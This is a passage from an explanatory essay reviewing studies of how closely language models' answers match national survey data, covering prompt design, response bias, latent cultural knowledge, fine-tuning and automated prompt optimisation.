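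Comparisons between groups of people are safer, because Wightman and colleagues found that differences in how often groups use the ends of the scale did not explain the main patterns. Averaged over the ten models, Swedes scored highest and Bulgarians lowest, with a gap of 0.09, or about one point on an 11-point scale. Muslims scored lowest of all religious groups, and Protestants scored 0.05 higher than the groups at the bottom. People comfortable with their household income scored 0.04 higher than those in the greatest difficulty, and scores also rose with education. Men and women differed by less than 0.01.

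To test whether Sweden came first just because it has many well-off, educated and secular people, the researchers reweighted each country's sample so that all countries had roughly the same social make-up. The differences between countries barely shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, which had the largest differences, the standard deviation across countries fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294. A Swede and a Bulgarian of the same age, income and religion therefore still tend to differ in how far they agree with the models.

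Country alone explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variation in individuals' scores, depending on the model, which is at least as much as 15 social characteristics explained together. All these factors combined still left more than half the variation unexplained. On the 21 questions about personal values, country explained much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium. The claim that a model "resembles Sweden" therefore holds better for opinions on current issues than for more abstract values. In both cases, it describes a modest tendency among people who differ a great deal.

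### The same spread

Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times, so they could also measure how much a model's answers vary. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times to 77 per cent of the questions it answered, and on average about one reply in 20 differed from its most common answer. At the other extreme, DeepSeek V4 gave the same answer every time to 15 per cent of questions, and about five replies in 20 differed from its most common answer. By comparison, 20 Swedes chosen at random would rarely all pick the same point on an 11-point scale.

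Whether this consistency counts against the model depends on whether the runs stand for one person or many. One Swede who answered the same question 20 times would mostly repeat herself, so Claude's consistency is humanlike if the model is treated as one respondent. It is a failure only if the 20 runs stand for 20 people, as they do when researchers use a model in place of a sample of people. A few dozen runs of Claude Opus 4.6 would then make it look as if people in a country hardly disagree.

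Allowing a model's answers to vary can also change their average. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 143 questions from the World Values Survey. It rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared gaps between model and population. When Mistral reasoned before answering and its words were sampled at random, its gap from the United States was 0.022, within the range of gaps between Western countries (0.009 to 0.024). At temperature 0, without random sampling, the gap was 0.188, far more than the largest gap between two countries in the study, which was 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

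An experiment with shoppers shows the reverse problem, in which the models' answers have a good average but the wrong spread. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used unpublished data from a 2010 Korean survey, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Under 12 different promotions, people had said whether they would buy instant noodles, which of three brands they would buy and how many packets. Ten models answered the same questions. These were not default answers, because the prompts described individual respondents, but those descriptions should have made the models' answers more varied.

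Moon and colleagues compared the models with a benchmark that predicts the pooled distribution of all the human answers, whatever the promotion. On the number of packets, every model did worse than the benchmark. The benchmark's average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.64 packets, compared with 1.47 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet Gemini tracked how the average quantity changed between promotions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77, so comparing only averages would have made it look like a good substitute for the shoppers.

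Several models, however, comfortably beat the benchmark on choice of brand, and the best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had a correlation of 0.96 with the human pattern. Four models answered that they would buy under every promotion. It may be easier for models to reproduce a split between three named brands than the few people who buy far more than most, but a single survey about noodles is not enough to establish that.

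### Uncertainty about the same questions

A model's answers could vary by the right amount overall but too much on some questions and too little on others. Suppose people split 50–50 on one question and 95–5 on another. A model that splits 70–30 on both varies about as much as they do on average, but its answers don't show that the first question is controversial and the second is not.

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) compared people's and language models' answers about situations where a local custom conflicts with a personal preference. In one, a guest at a meal in India would like to start while the food is hot, but custom says to wait for the host. They recruited 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States and collected 4,098 judgements on 63 situations. Participants said what they would do themselves and what would be socially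 appropriate. Five small open models and GPT-5.4-mini answered the same two questions.

The models were reasonably good at picking the majority's choice, especially GPT-5.4-mini, but less good at matching the size of the majority. With no persona in the prompt, the share of answers that put the preference first was off by an average of 9 percentage points for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, 19 for Qwen and 28 for OLMo. Telling the models which country, age and gender to assume reduced the error for Qwen and OLMo but raised DeepSeek's to 13 points.

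To measure uncertainty, Borah and colleagues gave the models different personas and checked whether their answers varied most in the situations where people disagreed most. The highest correlation, for GPT-5.4-mini, was 0.24, which means that people's disagreement accounts for about 6 per cent (0.24 squared) of the differences in how much the model's answers varied.

That figure doesn't quite measure default answers, because the variation came from changing the persona. It is probably also too low. The survey yielded about 33 answers per question for each situation, and far fewer from any one country, so the measure of human disagreement is noisy, and even a perfect model would have had a correlation below 1. Still, only severe noise could reduce a close match to 0.24.

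People disagreed most about situations in their own country. They may know the exceptions to their own customs but think of foreign customs as fixed rules. If so, a model lacks the kind of knowledge that people have only about places where they have lived, and text written by outsiders would not supply it.

Declining to answer is another sign of uncertainty, and the European study found some overlap between the questions that models and people left unanswered. Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions because at least one model never answered them, and four of these were among the questions people most often left blank. The reasons may well differ, since a person may skip a question about an institution she knows nothing about, while a model may refuse because its developers trained it to avoid taking sides. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no usable answer in 21 per cent of its replies and Mistral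 Large in less than 1 per cent, which looks more like a difference in company policy than in how unsure the models were.

### The same relations between answers

People's opinions on different questions are often correlated. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is also more likely to think that mothers of small children should stay at home. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for people and across whole conversations for models. It then reduced the difference between two such tables of correlations to a single distance.

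Between the human populations in the study, this distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral's distance from the United States was 1.62, in the same condition that had given it the closest match to American averages of any model. Its answers were too strongly correlated with one another, with an overall correlation strength of 2.80, against about 1.66 for people. Llama 3 matched the American averages less well, but its correlations were about as strong as people's, at 1.70. Its distance was still 1.29, so these correlations were often between different questions than in people's answers. Each model answered all the questions in one conversation and could refer back to its earlier answers, which may have strengthened the correlations.

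Answers can also be linked for a reason unrelated to opinions. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models five personality scales and 24 measures of attitudes to risk. The risk measures included both questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Forty-six of the models were open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were commercial, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. The researchers asked each question in a new conversation.

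Questionnaire designers guard against careless agreement by wording some items in reverse. On the scale for neuroticism, "I worry about things" has a counterpart in "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. On a scale from 1 to 5, Meyer and colleagues separate the trait from the bias with two formulas, where F is the average answer to items worded forwards and R the average answer to items worded in reverse:

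trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anxious person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Calm person | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Model that leans towards agreeing | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Model that leans towards disagreeing | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The correlation between the two items is negative for the two people, since the one who gives a higher answer to one item gives a lower answer to the other. It is positive for the two models. The model that gives 4 twice has agreed both that it worries and that it keeps its cool, so its answers show that it tends to agree, but not whether it is anxious.

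Among 20,993 people, the correlations on the five personality scales ranged from −0.69 to −0.82, while among the 56 models they ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. The researchers calculated that bias accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models and 9 to 16 per cent of those between people. Five models gave the same number for all 300 personality items, but the correlations among models stayed positive when those five were excluded.

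Some models leaned towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom, so models don't simply agree with everything. Meyer and colleagues therefore doubt that training models to please their users explains the result, because nearly all of them should then lean towards agreement.

A positive correlation also describes differences between models, so it can arise even if each model answers sensibly. For example, one calm model might answer the pair of items with 2.3 and 4.3, and another with 1.7 and 3.7. Both have a trait score of 2, but the model with the higher first answer also has the higher second answer, so the correlation is positive. If developers train all assistants to seem calm and agreeable, the remaining differences between them will be mostly bias. Meyer and colleagues partly answer this objection with the finding that the models' trait scores clustered near the midpoint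 of the scale instead of at a calm or agreeable end. That makes it unlikely that most of the 56 models share a strong personality, though the few most capable ones could still have one.

The commercial models were less biased than the open ones. Across the measures that had enough items of both kinds, the average size of the bias was 0.23 in commercial models and 0.48 in open ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person's profile. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, the commercial models were no more biased than the median person.

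Scoring mistakes can exaggerate how much more models tend to agree than people do. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) corrects an earlier audit of 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents. In the human data, answers to 13 reverse-worded items had already been reverse-scored, but the audit compared them with unreversed model answers. With matching scores and a better index, GPT-5.4-mini's measured tendency to agree fell from 1.29 human standard deviations above people's to 0.21. The same mistake cannot explain Meyer and colleagues' result, because they calculated correlations separately for people and models, and the human correlations were negative, as expected for unreversed answers.

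The bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable when it is not. When all or nearly all the items were worded in the same direction, Cronbach's alpha for the models' answers was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as evidence of a stable trait. When half the items were reversed, the correlations between answers nearly disappeared, and on one task alpha fell to −0.52. Across the 29 measures, the share of reversed items had a correlation of −0.95 with how consistent the models' answers seemed, compared with −0.41 for people's answers.

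Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk, not cultural values, but the cultural map has the same weakness. Two of its questions use ten-point scales, one asking how important God is and the other how justifiable abortion is. A high number counts as traditional on the first and secular on the second. A devout person tends to give a high number to the first and a low one to the second, but a model that tends to choose high numbers would give high ones to both. Those answers would largely cancel out, so the map would place the model where a moderate country would be, even though its answers reflected only a habit of choosing high numbers.

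## Asking a model to answer for a country, and what it knows about that country

A model whose default answers are close to Finland's may still know what people in Jordan think. Here, a model "knows" something about a country if some prompt, or a little further training, could bring that information into its answers. The obvious way to find out is to ask the model to answer as someone from that country. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was born and lived in Jordan, its answers moved almost to Jordan's position on the cultural map, but the same kind of instruction for Finland moved them away from Finland's. A poor match like the one for Finland could mean that the model lacks information about the country or that it has the information but does not use it when it answers, and better prompts can help only in the second case.

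### Four ways to name a country

Wedgwood and colleagues tested how much the prompt matters. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, for 13 pairs of a language and a country, such as Arabic and Egypt or English and Kenya. One version of each question was in the pair's language and named no country. The others used the persona and forecasting prompts described earlier, and a prompt that gave only the user's country ("I am from Kenya").

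They took each model's answer to the plain English question, B, as a baseline. If R is the model's answer to one of the four versions, H the distribution of people's answers and d a distance between 0 and 1, then

shift = d(R, B)

directional alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

The shift measures how far the prompt moved the model's answer, and directional alignment measures how much closer the answer moved to the country's. The last four columns of the table give directional alignment.

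| Prompt | Shift, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language only | 0.137 | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User from the country | 0.166 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Persona | 0.193 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Forecast | 0.261 | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

When GPT-5.4 made a forecast, its answers moved by 0.261 but came only 0.073 closer to the country's. This can happen when a model overshoots. Suppose everyone in a country picks the second of four ordered options, and the model's baseline answer is the first. If the prompt moves the model to the second option, the shift and the alignment are both 0.33. If it moves the model to the third, the shift is 0.67 but the alignment is zero, because the third option is as far from the country's answer as the first. If it moves the model to the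 fourth, the shift is 1 and the alignment is −0.33.

Some of the real movement was in the wrong direction. Qwen's forecasts for Great Britain, Canada and the United States had negative alignment (−0.020, −0.030 and −0.012). About 40 per cent of its answers for these countries got worse, and a quarter improved.

Forecasting did better than role play in three of the four models, winning on all 13 pairs in both GPT-5.4 and Gemini and on 11 of 13 in Qwen. In Claude, it did better on only seven pairs, which is about chance. The Gemini result is a little less certain because Gemini gave usable answers to 86 per cent of the role-play questions but only 79 per cent of the forecasting ones, so the two scores are based on partly different questions.

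Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the forecasting prompt sets a different task. A model playing a Kenyan may still give its own answer with some Kenyan details added, while a model given the forecasting prompt is told to predict what Kenyans say. The instruction to fall back on "your view" may have added to the persona prompt's problem, since "your" could mean the model's or the Kenyan's. But the phrase makes even less sense in a forecasting prompt, and forecasts still did better.

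The same model answered both prompts, so missing knowledge cannot explain the difference between its answers. When asked to predict, GPT-5.4 supplied information about these countries that its persona answers left out. A study that used only the persona prompt would have underestimated the model's knowledge of them.

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, found a similar advantage for forecasts about the Middle East and North Africa. They gave 26 models 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, covering 16 countries. They scored each answer by its distance from the country's average, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the opposite end of the scale. On 29 questions about sensitive topics such as homosexuality and gender equality, a persona prompt scored 0.031 higher than a prompt that named no country,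 and a forecasting prompt scored 0.081 higher.

However, the forecasts clustered more tightly around the country's average than the personas' answers did, so they matched the full range of people's answers slightly less well (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.451, compared with 0.435 for the personas). Forecasts are probably the better choice for estimating a country's mean, but personas may be better for simulating a sample of its people.

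### What the forecasts got right and wrong

In Wedgwood and colleagues' study, the gains were largest for countries far from the models' baseline. Jordan gained most in three of the four models, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also had large gains. GPT-5.4's gains for Great Britain, Canada and the United States were only 0.010 to 0.025. As with Finland on the cultural map, the baseline had less room to improve, so the small gains do not mean that the model has less information about Britain than about Jordan.

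GPT-5.4 did much better on religion and science than on trust in institutions. Its forecasts gained 0.187 on religion and science, and they put the three Arab countries well above the world average in religiosity and China, Canada and Britain well below it. On trust in institutions, it greatly overestimated trust in India, missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report, and placed several low-trust countries too close to the middle. It also predicted that Argentina and Colombia would be slightly more optimistic about science than the world average, when respondents there were less optimistic than average.

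Excessive caution could explain the forecasts for the low-trust countries, but not a forecast on the wrong side of the average. The models seem to have a rough picture of each country that is good on well-known differences between countries, such as religion, but poor on subjects that outsiders write about less.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The American default described earlier came from a survey of everyday behaviour, which is also a harder test. Eriksson and colleagues compared the four models' estimates for each of the 90 societies with the average ratings people there gave to the 150 scenarios, each describing a behaviour in a particular situation. The models were predicting these ratings, so role play cannot explain their errors.

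The researchers measured the size of the differences between societies separately from their pattern. They measured size by dividing the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by that of the survey averages, so a ratio of 1 means the two vary equally. They measured pattern by correlating the estimates with the survey averages across societies. The correlation is high if the model's estimates are higher for societies where people find the behaviour more acceptable. They calculated both measures for each scenario and averaged each across scenarios. The last column instead compares scenarios within one society.

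| Model | Size of differences between societies | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The models predicted fairly well which behaviour people in general accept, but poorly how societies differ. They estimated the differences at less than half their measured size. Sampling error in the survey explains little of this, since correcting for it raised the ratios of estimated to measured differences only to between 0.47 and 0.54. A similar correction for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raised the correlations across societies to between 0.26 and 0.40.

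The underestimated differences look like timidity, as if the models knew the pattern but played it down. The correlations suggest otherwise. Suppose we multiply a model's estimated differences by some factor b to bring them as close as possible to the real ones. If r is the correlation and s the size ratio, the factor that minimises the squared error is

b = r / s

For GPT-5 this is 0.27 / 0.49, or about 0.55, and for the other models it is between 0.49 and 0.70. These figures are rough because r and s are averages over scenarios. To improve the estimates, we would have to shrink the differences further. A forecaster with so little information about how societies vary should keep its guesses close to the average, and the models don't do this enough, so telling them to guess further from the average would make the errors larger.

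The models did much better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The four models largely agreed on which behaviours were easy, and these were mostly the ones that survey participants described as vulgar. The models' average accuracy on a behaviour had a correlation of 0.88 with how often people called it vulgar, although this is provisional because there were only 15 behaviours. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences of this kind. Travel writers may warn visitors not to kiss in public, but they are unlikely to describe how people feel about talking in a library.

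That explanation makes missing knowledge the more likely problem. If the prompts were the whole problem, the same prompt probably wouldn't work for kissing and fail for talking. Rewording the prompt also made only a modest difference. When the researchers asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was, without mentioning survey participants, GPT-5.4's correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.31 on 30 scenarios, but Gemini's stayed at 0.26. Asking GPT-5 about university students, who made up most of the human sample, raised its correlation with students' ratings from 0.28 to 0.30.

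Errors were smaller in more developed societies. People in those societies also tended to have more typical norms and to distinguish more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and most of the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for these two features. The smaller errors therefore may not mean that the models know rich countries better. The researchers conclude that their data cannot show whether the models lack knowledge about societies, fail to use it or convert it badly into numbers.

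### Asking in the country's own language

Much of what people write about life in Turkey is in Turkish, so a Turkish prompt might give access to knowledge that an English one does not. Eriksson and colleagues tested this with 16 societies and 30 scenarios. Using the local language raised the average correlation across societies by 0.04 to 0.12, depending on the model. The estimated differences between societies also grew but remained too small.

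Some of that growth did not reflect differences between the societies. The researchers also asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. Claude Opus 4.6's differences between the four were 0.41 times their real size with English prompts, and 0.80 times when it answered for each country in that country's language. But for every point a country's real rating was above the average, Claude's estimate was 0.40 points above it in English and 0.41 in the local languages. Its answers had spread out without following the survey any more closely, which is what would happen if each language simply raised or lowered the ratings.

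Comparing countries that share a language is a cleaner test. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models reproduced the differences between their answers, in either English or Arabic. Zahraei and colleagues found that their models gave all 14 Arabic-speaking countries the same answer to 46.5 per cent of questions when asked in English and 66.5 per cent when asked in Arabic. Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish also lowered the average accuracy score by 0.016 to 0.092, depending on the language and the prompt. The researchers point out that many of these models are weaker in those languages, so the drop may have little to do with culture.

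Asking a model questions in the local language seems to help more with facts and customs than with opinions. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) had native speakers rate models' replies to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. The models generally did better when asked in the local language than in English. The gap was smaller for everyday common sense, perhaps because locals rarely state what everyone around them takes for granted.

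Skill in a language also does not guarantee that a model will match local opinion. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested older models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, with the language as the only clue to the country. Google's Gemma models matched local opinion better as their language skills improved, but OpenAI's did not, except in English. In Wedgwood and colleagues' study, Jais-2-8B, a small model built for Arabic, had an average alignment of −0.022 when it forecast answers from the three Arab countries, while the four large models scored between 0.036 and 0.121. Jais is so much smaller than the other models that the comparison is weak evidence about the value of Arabic training data, but it does show that building a model for a local language is not enough to make it forecast local answers well.

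### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

The clearest case of a model failing to use what it knows involves units of measurement. For *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote conversations that hinted at a user's country, for example by mentioning a French online shop. The user then asked about a picture, such as what temperature it showed. A French user would expect the answer in Celsius, and an American user in Fahrenheit.

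The researchers tested the two steps separately. When asked which country the user came from, the models were about 80 per cent accurate with one clue and almost perfect with two. But when asked only for an answer suited to the user, they often chose the wrong unit. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap, and nearly all of it in the larger models. The models must therefore have been able to identify both the user's country and its units, but failed to use them together.

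This failure may be less common when a prompt names the country, as it does in most survey studies. When Miao and colleagues had the user state the country, the gap narrowed in every family of models except Llama. Units are also much easier to get right than opinions, because a country has an official temperature scale, but its people disagree about abortion. A model could connect "Egypt" with everything it has learned about Egyptians without having learned how many of them think abortion is ever justifiable.

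Researchers can also look for knowledge in a model's internal activity. In *The Culture Within*, the distances between 43 countries in the activity of three open models correlated at 0.28 to 0.52 with the countries' distances on the World Values Survey. Geographic distance alone correlated at 0.25 with the survey distances, so geography does not explain the whole pattern. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that linear probes on Gemma 2 (9B) could identify which of 22 countries a statement was about. Their accuracy was modest but far above the 4.5 per cent expected by chance.

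Neither result proves that the model uses this information when it answers. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) repeats this standard caution about probes. Here that is almost an advantage, because we are looking for information the model has but doesn't use. But a model can encode that Jordan is more similar to Egypt than to Sweden without encoding how Jordanians answer a particular question.

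Zahraei and colleagues looked for that more specific knowledge. When a model declined to answer, they read the probabilities it gave to the answer options, rescaled them to add up to one and calculated the average answer. On the 29 sensitive questions, these averages scored higher against the survey (0.718) than the answers models did write (0.690). The probabilities also matched the full distribution of people's answers better, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.259 compared with 0.320. The pattern appeared in 19 of the 23 models trained further after pretraining.

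The hidden answer can land near a country's mean more easily than a written answer because it is an average of probabilities and can fall between two options. The researchers reply that a flaw in the method should affect all questions alike, and they found no such gap on moderately sensitive ones. That is fair, but the gap is less than 3 per cent of the scale, and it disappeared when they used a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, although the better match to the full distribution shrank but remained.

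The researchers also compared the probability a model gave to the majority answer in the country named in the prompt with the probability it gave to the majority answers of other countries. In most models, the first was equal to the second or slightly higher. The probabilities may therefore reflect the views of people across the region, or of people anywhere, more than those of Algerians in particular. Models know more about sensitive topics than their written replies show, but there is little sign that they have detailed knowledge of each country.

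### What training on human answers adds

If a model already knows about a country, a modest amount of training on survey answers might teach it to use that knowledge, including on questions it has never seen. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, trained models on part of the World Values Survey in two stages. The models first learned to match the distribution of answers in each group of respondents, and then to match how answers change between groups that differ in one respect, such as living in a town or the countryside. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between Qwen3-32B's answers and people's, where a lower number means a closer match.

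| | New questions | New populations | Both new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | 0.088 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| Improved prompt | 0.091 | 0.103 | 0.104 |
| After training | 0.051 | 0.062 | 0.069 |

A more elaborate prompt barely reduced the distance, but training cut it by about 40 per cent for questions or populations absent from the training data, and by about a third when both were absent. Training may have helped the model use knowledge it already had. It could also have taught the model how people everywhere tend to fill in questionnaires, for example that they seldom all choose the same option, which would bring its answers closer to every population's without any knowledge of a particular one.

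*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared trained models with simple rules for predicting individual respondents' answers in 12 countries. The models were given short descriptions of each respondent's age, sex, religion and broad values. Training Tulu 3 70B on 15 questions raised its accuracy on six others from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent. Always giving the most common answer to each question, whatever the country, would have scored 52.6 per cent. Always giving the most common answer in the respondent's country would have scored 63.2 per cent, which is better than the trained model did even with a description of each person's values.

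Training also made the model's predictions for people within a country more alike. The standard deviation of Tulu's predictions fell from 0.64 to 0.50 times that of the human answers, and for Nigeria it was only 0.11 times. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 did not help, because the trained model assigned such high probability to its chosen answers that only 3.7 per cent of them changed. Part of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from predictions moving towards the typical answer.

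An experiment with prompts comes closer to separating the two explanations. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and Sang, 2025) asked models survey questions for 18 countries after giving them a summary of each country's norms. In one condition, the model wrote the summary from only the country and the topic, so the summary added no outside information. In another, the prompt for writing the summary also included the most common answers to five survey questions on the topic. The largest model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 65.55 out of 100 with no summary, 66.40 with the summary written without survey answers and 68.24 with the one based on them. Restating information the model already had added 0.85 points, and new information added another 1.84. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with smaller gains (0.64 and 1.03), while a 7-billion-parameter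 one hardly improved.

These are small, fairly old models, and a single summary written by the model may not include everything it learned in training. Still, answers to just five related survey questions helped about twice as much as the model's summary.

Guo and colleagues trained four models on native speakers' ratings of replies. They argue that such training mostly helps models that start out strong, which would fit the idea that it brings out existing knowledge. On questions about China, Mistral-7B rose only from 3.53 to 3.61 out of 10, while Gemma2-9B rose from 6.49 to 6.89. But Llama 3.1 (8B) improved most, from 3.78 to 4.88, although it started almost as low as Mistral. A low score before training can apparently mean either that a model has little relevant knowledge or that it has a fair amount but gives poor answers.

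### An experiment that would separate the two explanations

To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to teach a model how to answer for a country without giving it any information in training about the country it will be tested on. The everyday-norms data would suit this well because they cover 90 societies.

Researchers could set aside a third of the societies and a third of the behaviours, then train one copy of a model on the remaining ratings and a second copy on the same ratings with the names of the societies shuffled. Both copies would learn the rating scale and what people in general find acceptable, but only the first could learn to connect a society's name with what the model already knows about it. Both would then predict ratings for the societies and behaviours set aside. The score should measure only how well each copy predicts a society's differences from the average,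 because otherwise a copy could do well by learning what is typical everywhere.

If the copy with the real names did clearly better than both the shuffled copy and the best available prompt, the original model must have had more information about the test societies than appeared in its answers. A third copy would also be given the test societies' ratings of the other behaviours. If only this copy improved, the original model lacked the information. The societies set aside for testing should include whole regions, because a model trained on Egypt and Iraq could otherwise guess Jordan's norms from theirs, and its success would be little evidence of what information it had before that training.

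The two explanations also predict different results for particular behaviours. If the models know little about talking because people seldom write about it, training with the real names should improve their forecasts for kissing and flirting but leave the correlation for talking close to 0.07. If they have the knowledge but ordinary prompts don't elicit it, the correlation for talking should rise too. A rise would show that the models have this knowledge, but a low correlation would not show that they lack it, because a better training method might still elicit it.

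## Searching automatically for a prompt that matches a country

Researchers can also use software to search for a prompt that brings out what a model knows, without training the model. This is a stronger test than a hand-written prompt, because if the software tries dozens of prompts and keeps the one whose answers best match the survey, a poor match can't be due to a single bad wording. The search may still be at fault, for example because it tried too few prompts or scored them on the wrong measure.

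However, a good score is harder to interpret when it comes from a search. If 100 prompts are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best one will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, but it will lose that advantage on new data. A good score is therefore weak evidence of a match until researchers have tested the winning prompt on held-out questions or countries.

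### How the software finds a prompt

The two main experiments used DSPy, a programming framework that treats a prompt as a set of adjustable parts. The researcher specifies the input (say, a country and a survey question), the type of output (a number) and how to score the result. DSPy builds the prompt from an instruction and, optionally, some worked examples. A program called an optimiser then changes these parts to raise the score.

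COPRO, the simpler of two optimisers, changes mainly the instruction. A language model, the *proposer*, writes several alternatives to a basic starting instruction. The model under test answers the training questions with each alternative, and COPRO keeps the one with the best score. The proposer then receives the earlier attempts and their scores and writes new alternatives, and the process repeats for several rounds.

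MIPROv2 can search for an instruction and a set of examples together:

1. It samples or generates several sets of worked examples that could go into the prompt.
2. The proposer writes a range of instructions. One may stress the answer format, while another may ask the model to reason first.
3. The model under test answers a small batch of training questions with one combination of instruction and examples, and MIPROv2 scores the answers.
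4. A statistical model uses the scores so far to predict which untried combinations look promising, and MIPROv2 tries one of those next.
5. After many trials, it returns the best combination, which the researchers test on held-out data.

Ten instructions and ten sets of examples make 100 combinations, so trying each on 90 questions would take 9,000 answers. The statistical model reduces this to 750 answers, from 30 trials on batches of 25 questions.

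*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original MIPRO. In its developers' tests with Llama 3 (8B), MIPRO beat the alternatives on five of seven tasks, by up to 13 per cent in accuracy.

Worked examples make it harder to tell what a model already knows. A prompt that includes Egyptians' answers to other questions gives the model new information about Egypt as well as a better instruction, and either could explain a success. A failure is more informative, because the model had extra help.

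### Testing on new questions

Khan and colleagues presented their search at a conference in June 2025. They reused their 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and their sample of 15 countries, which included Brazil, Japan, Jordan, Nigeria and the United States. First they put all 180 questions to their five models with the hand-written persona prompt described earlier. Then they had MIPROv2 build a prompt with examples from the human answers to 90 of the questions, and tested it on the other 90.

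They treated each set of answers as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The distance between two lists x and y is the square root of the summed squared differences:

d(x, y) = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² )

They then divided the average distance between models and people by the average distance between people in different countries:

ratio = average d(model, human) / average d(human, human)

A ratio of 1 means a model is as far from the human answers as one country is from another. The hand-written prompt gave a ratio of 6.14, and the optimised prompt reduced it to 1.94. For the best single model under each prompt, the ratios were 5.66 and 1.38. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from other countries are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model playing someone from that country, even with the optimised prompt.

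A shuffling test like the one they used for the cover letters gave a reported p-value of 0.0, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. But the ratio measures only how close the models came to people, not whether naming Japan brought a model closer to Japan than to Brazil. That could happen even if the model stayed far from both. Khan and colleagues also give no ratio for a prompt without a country, so their figures don't show how much either prompt improved on the default.

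### Testing on new countries

In March 2026, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory reached a more favourable conclusion using the same software. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) repeated Tao and colleagues' cultural-map experiment with five open-weight models, then added an automatic search for prompts. When the prompt named no country, all five models' answers fell close together on the self-expressive side of the map, as those of OpenAI's models had. The hand-written prompt added only "You are a citizen of" and the country's name.

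The researchers searched for the instruction that gave the smallest average cultural distance over the training countries. They divided the countries into five groups, searched on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. They ran COPRO and MIPROv2 with two proposers, Llama 3.2 (1B) and GPT-OSS 120B. The table gives the average distance from the countries, and the last four columns use only test countries.

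| Model | No country | Hand-written | COPRO, small proposer | COPRO, large proposer | MIPROv2, small proposer | MIPROv2, large proposer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.217 | **0.973** | 1.206 | 1.021 | 1.496 | 1.350 |
| Llama 4 16×17B | 2.819 | 2.006 | 1.295 | 1.163 | 1.229 | **0.818** |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.085 | 2.008 | 2.400 | 2.250 | 2.182 | **1.499** |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.789 | 1.688 | 1.700 | 1.695 | 1.844 | **1.369** |
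| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.153 | 1.778 | 2.015 | 1.860 | 1.770 | **1.364** |

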